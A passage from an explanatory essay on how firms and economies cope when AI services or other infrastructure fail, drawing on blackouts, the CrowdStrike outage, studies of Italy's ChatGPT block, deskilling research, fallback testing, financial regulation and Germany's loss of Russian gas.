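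A firm's losses are limited if it can build a substitute. If its substitution time is ten days, then during a month-long stop it loses roughly ten days of work, pays for the substitute, and bears any losses from what the substitute does worse.

### Two blackouts and a faulty update

Failures of older infrastructure show how these terms behave in large, real interruptions. People often say that such a failure "paralyzed" a city or an industry, which is a stronger claim than it sounds because it implies that almost nothing could move.

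Winner mentioned the 1965 blackout without giving figures. The Federal Power Commission, which investigated it for the president, found that it began at 5:16 p.m. on November 9, when a protective relay at a hydroelectric plant in Ontario disconnected a line whose load exceeded the relay's setting but not the line's capacity. The load shifted to neighboring lines, which disconnected in turn, and within minutes about 30 million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States had no electricity.

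Elevators, traffic lights and electric trains stopped. About 800,000 people were in the New York subway, and some spent the night there. Telephones kept working because the exchanges had their own batteries and generators. Radio stations with generators stayed on the air, and people listened on transistor sets. The longest interruptions lasted about 13 hours, partly because some power stations needed outside electricity to restart.

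"Paralysis" describes the subway that evening, but not the whole city. The timing probably kept the cost down, since most offices were closing anyway and had power back by the time staff returned the next morning, or soon after. The same failure at nine that morning would have cost much more.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 began during working hours, at 12:33 p.m. Spanish time. Voltage on the grid rose too high, and power plants disconnected to protect their equipment, which pushed the voltage up further. Spain lost about 15 gigawatts of generation in five seconds, roughly 60% of what the country was using. Almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power.

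Trains stopped between stations, and rescuers evacuated about 35,000 passengers. Card payments failed in many shops, so people without cash could not buy food or batteries. Many mobile masts worked at first, then dropped out over the afternoon as their batteries ran down. Hospitals switched to generators and continued urgent treatment, though many postponed routine operations. Portugal's grid operator had restored its transmission network by about midnight, and Spain's by about four in the morning.

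Spain's main employers' organization estimated that the blackout cost €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of the country's annual output. That is a little over a third of what Spain produces in an average day. It was a quick estimate from an interested party, but the scale is plausible for an outage that lasted an afternoon and evening. The estimate leaves out the worst harm, which was the loss of life. Press reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain to the blackout, including a family of three poisoned by fumes from a generator they were using as a backup.

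For those hours in Spain and Portugal, "paralysis" fairly describes rail travel and is nearly accurate for much of ordinary commerce. It does not describe hospitals, and the paralysis of trains and commerce was over within a day.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent computers running Microsoft Windows a faulty update that crashed them and kept them from restarting normally. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But they belonged largely to big organizations, so airlines could not check in passengers, doctors could not open records, and some broadcasters went off the air. The failure did not affect electricity, telephones, the internet, Apple computers, or Windows machines without CrowdStrike's software.

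CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but in most cases somebody still had to restart each affected machine in a special mode and delete a file. Six days later, the company reported that 97% of the affected systems were working again. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million. Other large American airlines recovered faster. Delta had aircraft, fuel and crews, but its scheduling software could not process the changes fast enough, so the airline struggled to match crews to flights.

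That is much closer to apraxia in the medical sense than to paralysis. Parametrix, a company that models such losses for insurers, estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. On these estimates, a software error that didn't cut the power cost more than a blackout across nearly all of Spain, though the two figures cover different things and neither is precise.

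The formula should therefore count the hours until work is back to normal, which can be far longer than the fault itself. CrowdStrike's fault lasted 78 minutes, but the disruption at Delta lasted five days. Recovery from most AI outages should be easier, because the customer's own computers are undamaged and a failed request will usually work later. Recovery can take longer if an agent stopped halfway through changing a database, because somebody has to find out how far it got.

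### How often AI services fail

Ookla, which owns Downdetector, produced the best-known figures on AI outages. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), the company examined 3.72 million US user reports about four AI services and two cloud companies, covering January 1, 2025 to April 16, 2026. Major disruption days for the AI services rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

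According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, a service has a major disruption day when it gets more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. The measure therefore counts complaints, which can rise because a service fails more or because it has more users. If Ookla took the median over the whole 471 days, a fast-growing service would cross the threshold more easily at the end of the period than at the start, even if its failures were equally serious. ChatGPT, by contrast, is less likely to cross it because it gets many complaints on an ordinary day and needs an enormous failure to get ten times as many. Ookla also sells outage data to businesses, so it benefits if they worry about outages. The rise is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but it is safer to read it as eight times as many complaint spikes than as an eightfold drop in reliability.

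Companies' own outage records have a different bias, since a company may be slow to admit a failure. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected such records from status pages and other sources and removed duplicates. Among 17 companies that make AI models, he counted 709 disruptions to services used by developers, each lasting between one and 24 hours. They totaled 2,586.5 hours, an average of about three hours and forty minutes.

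Anthropic's developer services had 303 of these disruptions, totaling 838 hours, and OpenAI's had 175, totaling 887 hours, so OpenAI's disruptions lasted longer on average. A customer whose work can wait two hours but not five might well prefer more frequent but shorter disruptions, and would choose the wrong provider by relying on a ranking by number of bad days.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

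Researchers can't estimate the two shares in the formula from a service's failure rate alone. They need to study people who lose access to AI for reasons unrelated to their work. Economists call such an event a natural experiment. The first large one for chatbots took place in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over its handling of personal data. The block ended late that month, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

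Within three weeks of Italy's ChatGPT block, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, estimated its effect on programmers' output. They followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. If output changed after the block in Italy but not in the other two countries, the loss of ChatGPT was probably the cause. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

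That widely repeated number rests on narrow evidence. "Output" here meant releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. On a typical day only about 2.4% of the users published one, and the block lowered this share by 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organization on their profile. Broader measures, such as the amount of code people submitted, showed no statistically significant change.

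The economists also looked for signs that people were getting around the block. On its first working day, Italian searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 percentage points on Google's relative scale. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entrances to a network that disguises where traffic comes from, was about 9% higher over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that developers lost time looking for a way around the block and went back to normal once they found one.

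A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which no longer reports the headline result. They used data on over 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at the four working days before and after the block. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, except that users closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs or tasks to be done. On an average day, 1.4% of users closed at least one issue, and the block cut this share by about 0.45 percentage points, or nearly a third.

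Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought ChatGPT might have given beginners faulty code that they could not recognize as faulty, though they allowed that it might simply have distracted them. The result applies to the models of early 2023. Models have improved so much since then, and programmers use them for so much more, that nobody should expect beginners to gain from an outage now.

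*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered the whole ChatGPT block in Italy, plus the eight weeks before it and the four weeks after, and used France and Portugal for comparison. Across 88,022 GitHub users, it found that losing ChatGPT lowered output by 6.4%, counting new projects, saved changes to code and proposals to merge changes. Use of programming languages that were new to the developer fell by 8.4%. The paper attributes the difference from the earlier four-day result to the longer period it studied. Software goes through rounds of design, coding, testing and feedback, so a delay at one stage may not appear in the record for a week or more.

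That explanation is reasonable, though the two studies also covered different countries and used different measures. The longer study is probably the better guide to cost. Its 6.4% can replace both shares in the formula, because it already combines how much work the block affected with how much the developers failed to make up. For 1,000 programmers over 160 hours at $80 an hour, the formula then gives a cost of about $820,000, a third of the $2.56 million from scaling up the three-hour example.

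The 6.4% figure measures the effect of Italy losing legal access to one chatbot, so it is a poor basis for forecasting a month without AI in 2026. Many of the users had probably never worked with ChatGPT, which was four months old when the block began. Those who had could still use Copilot, GitHub's own coding assistant, and anyone determined enough could still reach ChatGPT.

### Outages as natural experiments

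Outages have since given researchers many more interruptions to study, all of them short. They are especially useful for research on financial markets, where people's actions are recorded minute by minute.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines 21 full outages of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with trading hours on American stock exchanges. It compares each five-minute interval during an outage with the same interval on the five previous trading days. During the outages, small investors traded 5.6% less by volume and made 6.3% fewer trades. So some of them consulted ChatGPT before buying or selling, and either waited for it or gave up on the trade, though the great majority of trades went ahead.

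The missing trades may not have been a cost. Prices became less volatile during the outages, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. The paper's explanation is that ChatGPT gives many people similar advice, so they overreact together, and without it their mistakes partly cancel out. If this is right, the value per hour in the formula was negative for the market as a whole, at least on those 21 occasions. The paper is early and has no data on individual accounts, and investors who switched to another chatbot would make the effect look smaller than it was.

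Wu's study is the most informative about which activities AI outages stop. It examines automated trading on Ethereum, a public ledger. Operators write small programs, store them on the ledger and use them to make trades, for example to buy a currency on one exchange and sell it for slightly more on another. The ledger records each new program and every trade, so Wu could measure building software separately from running it, which ordinary company data rarely allow.

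When a service from OpenAI or Anthropic failed for eight hours, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level that day. It was 82% the next day, 66% on the third day and 123% on the fourth, an average of about 15% below usual over the four days. Programs already in use kept trading. Price-difference trades ran at 99% of their normal rate during outages, which is no detectable change.

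This measurement shows the difference between software that AI helped to write and software that needs AI to run. The trading programs have to act in a fraction of a second, and a request to a large model takes several seconds, so nobody would build one that had to query a model first.

The daily figures also allow a rough check on the share not made up later. The shortfalls on the first three days add up to 85% of one normal day's releases. The surplus on the fourth day was 23% of a normal day's releases, so nearly three quarters of the shortfall was still missing when the count ended, compared with the half assumed in the worked example. Some of the rest may have arrived later in the week. The estimates are also imprecise. The loss over the four days could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 31% of normal releases, and the rebound on the last day could be chance.

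Two other reasons for caution are that Wu could not see which operators used AI tools, and that he tested many outcomes on two ledgers and not all of those outcomes changed. Releases of other kinds of programs by the same accounts barely declined, which he takes as a sign that the effect is specific to trading software. But it is a little odd that people who can't release one kind of program without AI keep releasing others. Perhaps the others are routine copies. One type of trade, the forced sale of a borrower's collateral, did fall sharply during outages. Wu leaves this drop unexplained because these sales depend on price swings and part of the drop seems to have started before the outages.

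An older result suggests that interruptions do less harm in other jobs. Wu cites work by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that customer-support agents with several months' experience of an AI assistant kept their speed gains when it went down, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. This cannot happen where an AI system has replaced the agents instead of suggesting answers to them.

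### Weeks without a substitute

None of this evidence comes from a long interruption when people had no alternative. The average disruption in Wu's archive lasted less than four hours, which people can wait out, and another provider was nearly always available. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) records that several chatbots failed at once on September 3, 2026, but Ticong calculates that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down together for only 93 minutes.

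Losses that are small in these conditions could still be very large in a general stop, when there is no other provider to switch to. A firm can hire temporary staff within two days if it is the only firm looking, but that estimate is no longer reliable if every firm in the city calls the same agencies on the same morning. Substitution times measured one firm at a time are therefore too short for a stop that affects everyone.

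The daily cost of an interruption can also fall over time, because people learn and other inputs tend to replace a missing one more readily over a year than over an afternoon. Economists call this ease of replacement the elasticity of substitution. A month-long interruption could cost more or less per day than a three-hour one, and we can't tell which from the outage studies.

A few researchers have asked volunteers to go without any AI assistant for longer. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten heavy users in South Korea, most of them students, who did without for four working days and kept diaries. The participants put off some tasks until the study ended and dropped others. One stopped polishing her English in emails to her professor. Another rearranged her schedule and worked overtime because finding teaching materials took much longer.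 Only the dropped tasks would clearly count as lost in the formula. The overtime would count as work made up, at no cost, and the rougher emails would not appear.

The longest and largest trial is by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or a single day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead of AI. The researchers found no significant difference in how long the two groups worked.

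That is mildly reassuring, but hours worked don't measure output, since someone can work the usual eight hours and finish half as much. The trial was also open only to people who would give up AI for $40 a week, so each of them must have valued a week's access at about that or less. In the worked example, by contrast, a firm loses $48 per employee in three hours. The participants were pricing their own inconvenience, and an employer might have named a very different sum.

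Both trials also took AI away only from the participants. Their colleagues could still use it, and the firms they dealt with kept their chatbots and document systems. People who could not manage without AI also had a strong reason not to join. One of the students in South Korea told Oh and colleagues that she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and did not think she could.

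## Testing whether the work can go on without the system

Under the freight company's plan, eight clerks can take over the urgent customs forms within two hours. The plan could fail a year later even if every figure in it was correct when the manager wrote it. By then the clerks may have forgotten the tariff codes that the forms product looks up for them. The only list of customers with customs exemptions may be in the product's database. The company may also have dismissed three of the clerks because they had little left to do.

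In October 2020, a ransomware attack cut the University of Vermont Medical Center off from its electronic records for more than three weeks. Staff went back to paper, but the cancer center's treatment plans were in the computer system. According to The New York Times, the center turned away hundreds of patients, and its staff tried to reconstruct chemotherapy protocols from memory.

A written fallback plan is a prediction about what people will be able to do without the system, and the surest way to check that prediction is to have them carry out the plan.

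### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why the people a fallback plan relies on may no longer be able to do the work. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about the operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automated whatever they could and expected operators to take over when something went wrong, but automation deprives operators of the practice they need to take over.

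An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Because physical skills deteriorate without use, an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may perform like a beginner. The expert also has to take over when the process is probably behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual.

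Knowledge fades too, and classroom teaching does little to replace it, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. In manually controlled plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it. Similarly, an employee who takes over two hundred half-finished conversations from a failed chatbot has to read them before she can continue, even if she knows the job well.

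The automated plants of the early 1980s relied on people who had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge also reported concern that their successors would never have done so. A fallback can therefore work for years and then fail when the people with manual experience retire, even if nobody has forgotten anything.

Her remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. "If this suggestion is laughable", she wrote, they must at least practice on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. At one plant she knew, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, but manual control must also have kept the operators in practice.

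Bainbridge was writing about processes that can go out of control in minutes or seconds. In most office work, a clerk who is out of practice has time to look things up. The loss of skill there would probably mean slower work and more mistakes.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence that AI has this effect on experienced people comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that adopted an AI system in late 2021. The system marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen during an examination of the colon. The centers were in a trial that turned the system on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the doctors got used to it.

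In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without AI, or 22.4%. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

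The study was observational, and Poland suspended its colon cancer screening program at the same time, on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against blaming AI alone, in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

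The study's result is harder to interpret because, even with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had found before they had AI. Earlier randomized trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points, so it should have made up for a partial loss of unaided skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in their comparison groups had also lost skill. But it is equally possible that the heavier workload or a change in patients lowered detection in all examinations that winter, with or without AI. The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be due to chance.

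Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. The researchers' explanation is that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors' attention had slipped, and it might return quickly if the AI were gone for good, whereas in the study they knew the AI would be back within days.

In one of several letters the journal printed about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) objected to the word "deskilling". They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practice that part less and focus on other things, which is harmful only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear. They recommended measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular periods of work with the AI off. Three of the study's researchers replied that their work had been hypothesis-generating and that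 the next step was to test in proper trials whether the effect is real.

### Learning to code with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what people learn on the job when AI helps them. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

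Anthropic reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. The difference in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but large either way. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own.

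Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the keener learners may have asked better questions.

The experiment measured a failure to learn rather than forgetting, since none of the participants knew Trio beforehand, and it lasted only an hour or so. But Bainbridge's problem of the next generation would begin with the same failure. A refresher course can help a senior programmer who is out of practice, but not a junior one who never learned the skill.

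*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) provides some longer-term evidence, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those linked to teams in two elite competitions. The paper attributes this exception to selection by contests that ban AI, which favor people who use it alongside practice rather than instead of it. These findings are correlations, and the paper infers AI use from patterns in the records.

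*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale. It argues that data on AI adoption mostly record how workers use their existing skills, and seldom whether anyone is acquiring new ones. A firm could therefore keep up healthy-looking output for years while running out of people who could operate the fallback.

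### Unable or unwilling

People may also refuse to work without AI even when they can. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this while studying programmers' productivity. In early 2025, it had found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. It began a larger study that August with 57 programmers, who submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task.

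This time AI seemed to speed up the work. Programmers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with it and new recruits 4% less, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, because the people who valued AI most were choosing not to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

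Most of this apparent dependence is probably preference. The programmers had a median of ten years' experience, so most had learned their trade before these tools existed. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. That person can do the work without AI but doesn't want to. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the programmers' reluctance, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

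Preference still matters to a firm, because someone has to work the extra hours. If a job really takes ten times as long by hand, ten programmers with all their old skills can do only as much of it as one programmer with AI. The firm's substitution time may then be very long even though nobody has forgotten anything. But people will do things in an emergency that they would refuse to do for $50 an hour, so the refusals make firms look more helpless than they are.

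A test can help separate these causes by changing one condition at a time. If output rises as soon as the firm offers a bonus, the staff were holding back. If it rises over several days at the same pay, they were probably out of practice. If it stays low in both cases, they either lack the skill or have too few hours, and the firm can tell which by checking whether each person's work is wrong or just slow.

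### Winner's disconnection as a test

Winner proposed a similar test, in which people would disconnect technologies to learn from the result. He called it "epistemological Luddism", meaning Luddism for the sake of knowledge. The original Luddites smashed textile machines, but Winner did not want to destroy machines and ruled out anything that would endanger life or safety. A group would agree in advance to give up a technology, such as the car, television or telephone, for a time. He expected the members to go through something like an addict's withdrawal and wanted them to record each discomfort as "prime data". People who hoped to reform a factory or school could disconnect a crucial link in it and study the results, which he thought would most likely be some kind of chaos and confusion.

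He considered another version more significant, in which people stop repairing systems when they break down. This is a much worse test because nobody chooses when it starts or measures anything beforehand, and there may be no way to end it.

Winner wanted participants to ask whether to reconnect the technology at all, while a continuity planner only wants to know whether the work can go on without it. The same test can be used for both purposes if someone also records which parts of the technology nobody missed.

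He left the practical details open. Somebody running such a test has to make at least five decisions, shown here for the freight company's urgent customs forms, again with invented numbers:

| Decision | The company's choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Entering urgent forms | These cannot wait overnight |
| Group | All eight clerks | Volunteers would probably be the fastest |
| Duration | Three working days | Staff can get through one day on goodwill |
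| Measures | Minutes per form, errors, overtime | Speed alone would hide careless work |
| Condition for stopping early | More than 60 urgent forms still waiting at 4 p.m. | The goods are perishable |

The AI product handles the ordinary forms throughout the test. It also takes any urgent forms still unfinished at four o'clock, so that the test doesn't cause any fruit to rot.

On the first day, the clerks need 14 minutes for each form instead of the planned ten. They enter 257 of the 300 urgent forms and leave 43 for the product. By the third day they need 12 minutes and can enter all 300. So the fallback works, but only after practice and with no spare capacity. If one clerk is on vacation, the other seven can enter only 262 forms even at the faster speed. The manager needs more trained clerks, or she could have the existing ones do some forms by hand every week, much as Bainbridge recommended.

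It would help to know how fast the clerks were before they had the product. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment that included such a baseline. Participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then in a phase when they might be able to ask it for help, and finally without it again, so the researchers could compare each person's unaided performance before and after. A firm that already uses AI lacks this baseline unless it kept good records, but it can measure one before it adopts the next tool.

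Winner's safety condition also rules out live tests of some of the functions where a failed fallback would do the most harm. Hospitals can test these in simulations, or have staff use the fallback on copies of real cases while the patients' actual care relies on the normal system. Some live tests are possible in medicine. The Polish centers could switch off their AI on certain days because colonoscopy without it was still accepted care.

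### What regulators require of banks

Financial regulators already require firms to do part of this. Under British rules that took effect in March 2022, a bank must identify its important business services, such as making payments, and set an impact tolerance for each. The impact tolerance is similar to the tolerable outage and must include a length of time. Banks had until March 2025 to show that they could stay within these limits in "severe but plausible" scenarios.

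The rules largely let the bank choose the type of test, which can be a paper exercise, a simulation or a test on its live systems. A paper exercise can reveal a missing supplier or an out-of-date phone list, but it can't show that a clerk now needs 14 minutes to complete a form.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, also requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have plans for leaving the suppliers of technology services that support their critical or important functions. Firms must identify alternatives, work out how to move their data, and test the plans sufficiently. Their contracts must give them a transition period in which the old supplier keeps the service running.

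An exit plan of this kind therefore assumes some notice and a supplier that is still operating. A bank might have an excellent plan for changing providers over 18 months but not know what to do if its provider fails without warning. The Act deals with sudden failures separately, under business continuity, and requires continuity plans to be tested at least once a year.

Both sets of rules would improve on what most firms outside finance have to do. But a bank can satisfy them by preparing to move from one AI provider to another, and neither requires it to check whether it could manage if no provider were available. The EU also supervises some technology suppliers directly. Its first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

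### How the tests go wrong

The easiest mistake is to switch off too little. If the freight company's manager blocks only Provider X, the chat product will move to Provider Y and the test will look like a success. She has to block both providers at once to find out what happens when the data center they share fails.

In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system. Many of them could not get into their accounts, and some problems lasted for months. An investigation by the law firm Slaughter and May found that the company that built the system had run important performance tests on only one of the system's two data centers. Regulators later fined TSB nearly £49 million.

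Participants may also cheat. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Employees have their own phones and more reason than study participants to look competent, so a manager who merely asks them not to use AI may not find out how well they work without it.

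A test can also overstate how well staff can work without the system if everyone has prepared for it. Staff who know the date can clear their backlog the week before, and managers can choose a quiet month and cancel vacations. Some notice is necessary for safety, but after a first announced test, the firm could tell staff only that another will happen sometime in the next quarter.

A firm that counted only completed tasks would miss differences in quality until somebody had to repair the code. Some of METR's programmers said that their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote.

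Even a well-run test goes out of date. Two of the eight clerks who got through 300 forms in March may have left by November, and they may have been the ones who knew the tariff codes.

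## How embedded technologies have been removed in stages

The best evidence of what a firm or a country does when it permanently loses something it relied on comes from real removals. A three-day test can show whether eight clerks still know how to enter customs forms, but people adjust to a permanent loss over months and years, and many of them are outside the test.

Such removals test one of the three weak steps in Winner's argument, the inference that nobody can ever remove a system if its sudden failure would be disastrous. Germany faced the hardest test in 2022, when it lost its largest gas supplier within a few months.

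### Germany without Russian gas

When Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, Germany was buying about 55% of its gas from Russia. Most of it came by pipeline, and Germany had no terminal for unloading liquefied natural gas (LNG) from ships. Some Germans wanted an embargo to stop paying for the war. Others thought Russia might cut off the gas first.

Industry warned that losing gas would do severe economic damage. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, asked whether Germans wanted to "destroy our entire economy". The director of an industry-financed research institute spoke of 2.5 to 3 million more people out of work, and studies paid for by unions and business associations estimated a loss of 6% to 12% of the country's output. People feared the kind of chain of failures Winner had described, though nobody called it apraxia. Without gas there would be less glass, then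 fewer bottles, then less medicine, and finally hospitals that could not treat their patients.

On March 7, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) published a much milder forecast, *What if?*, which they had put together in ten days. They assumed that other suppliers could replace only a small part of the Russian gas, leaving Germany without half its usual supply. Power stations could save 20% of the usual supply by burning coal instead, which left a 30% shortfall for factories, homes and offices. They expected this to cost between 0.5% and 3% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the first year, compared with the 4.5% the pandemic had cost in 2020. They advised that if Germany wanted an embargo, it should start at once so that people had the summer to prepare.

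Few politicians believed them. *What if?* (2024), the version published in a journal two years later, recounts that the foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, had predicted "lights out" if Russian energy stopped. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't work, and the government kept buying Russian energy.

Russia then cut the supply itself. In June it reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40% of capacity, then to about 20%, and on August 31 it stopped the flow. Explosions wrecked the pipeline four weeks later.

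The German economy did not collapse. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany used 20% less gas than in the same months of earlier years, with industry using 26% less and households 17% less. Moll and Schularick had helped to write the original forecast, so they were in effect assessing their own work, but the output figures are official statistics.

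The feared chain of failures did not happen either. Output in the industries that use the most energy, such as chemicals, metals and paper, fell by nearly 20%, while the rest of industry declined only slightly. BASF, for example, made much less ammonia at its main site in Ludwigshafen, but it produced more at its plants abroad and imported what it needed. Firms further down the supply chain could use this ammonia just as well as ammonia made in Germany.

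The engineers who said gas was irreplaceable were often right about their own equipment, since a furnace built for gas can't burn oil the next morning. Moll and colleagues argue that the mistake was to assume the same of the whole economy, where customers can buy from another factory or use a different product. They also note that the government took its advice mostly from companies that had bet heavily on cheap Russian gas. Winner's remarks on energy shortages point to the same conflict of interest.

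### What the elasticity changes

Most of the gap between the forecasts came from different assumptions about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far people shift from one input to others when that input's relative price rises. With an elasticity of 0.1, a 10% rise in the price of gas makes firms use about 1% less of it relative to everything else. With an elasticity of zero, they use the same proportions at any price.

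Bachmann and colleagues obtained their most pessimistic figures from a formula that keeps this elasticity constant. The French economist François Geerolf (2023), in *The "Baqaee-Farhi approach" and a Russian gas embargo*, writes it out in full and criticizes it at length. If all other inputs stay in use, it can be simplified to:

Share of output that remains = [s × q^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − s)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

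Here s is the input's share of the economy before the cut, q is the fraction of the input left, and σ is the elasticity. If an input with a 4% share is cut by 30% and the elasticity is 0.1, then q is 0.7 and its exponent is −9, which gives about 24.8. Multiplying by 0.04 gives 0.99, and adding 0.96 gives 1.95. Raising that to the power of −1/9 gives 0.93, so output falls by about 7%.

The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities and deeper cuts, always with a share of 4%. At elasticities of 0 and 1 the formula would divide by zero, so those rows show the values it approaches.

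| Elasticity | Output lost if the input falls 30% | Output lost if it falls 80% | Output lost if it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 7.2% | 71% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 14% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 6.2% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 4.4% | 7.8% |

The top row represents Winner's account, in which every significant link works like the engine in a car. A carmaker with 30% fewer engines makes 30% fewer cars, however little an engine costs, because each car needs one and nothing can replace it. In the second row, even a slight ability to substitute reduces the loss from a 30% cut from 30% to about 7%.

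The second row, for an 80% cut, is much less reassuring. In 2013 the economist Larry Summers mocked colleagues who might reason that because electricity is only 4% of the economy, losing 80% of it could shrink the economy by no more than about 3%. Geerolf quotes the joke to criticize the German forecast. But the formula gives about 3% only if electricity is assumed to be fairly easy to replace. With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss is 71%, which is roughly what Summers thought any sensible person would expect.

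The last column shows that for any elasticity up to 1, output falls to zero when the input disappears, so people can use less of such an input but never do without it. Removing it completely requires an elasticity above 1, which in practice means having a true alternative, not just using less. Germany did not try to give up gas altogether, but it could manage without any Russian gas because Norwegian gas burns equally well.

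Elasticities also tend to rise with time, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. Moll and colleagues mention a German glassmaker that converted its melting furnaces from gas to fuel oil, which would have been impossible overnight. Suppose the elasticity for some input is 0.1 in the first month and 0.5 after two years. A 30% cut in that input then reduces output by 7.2% if it comes without warning and by 1.7% if everybody has had two years to prepare, so notice alone prevents about three quarters of the loss. Blackouts can't be used to measure this effect because they come without notice and end before anyone can rebuild a furnace.

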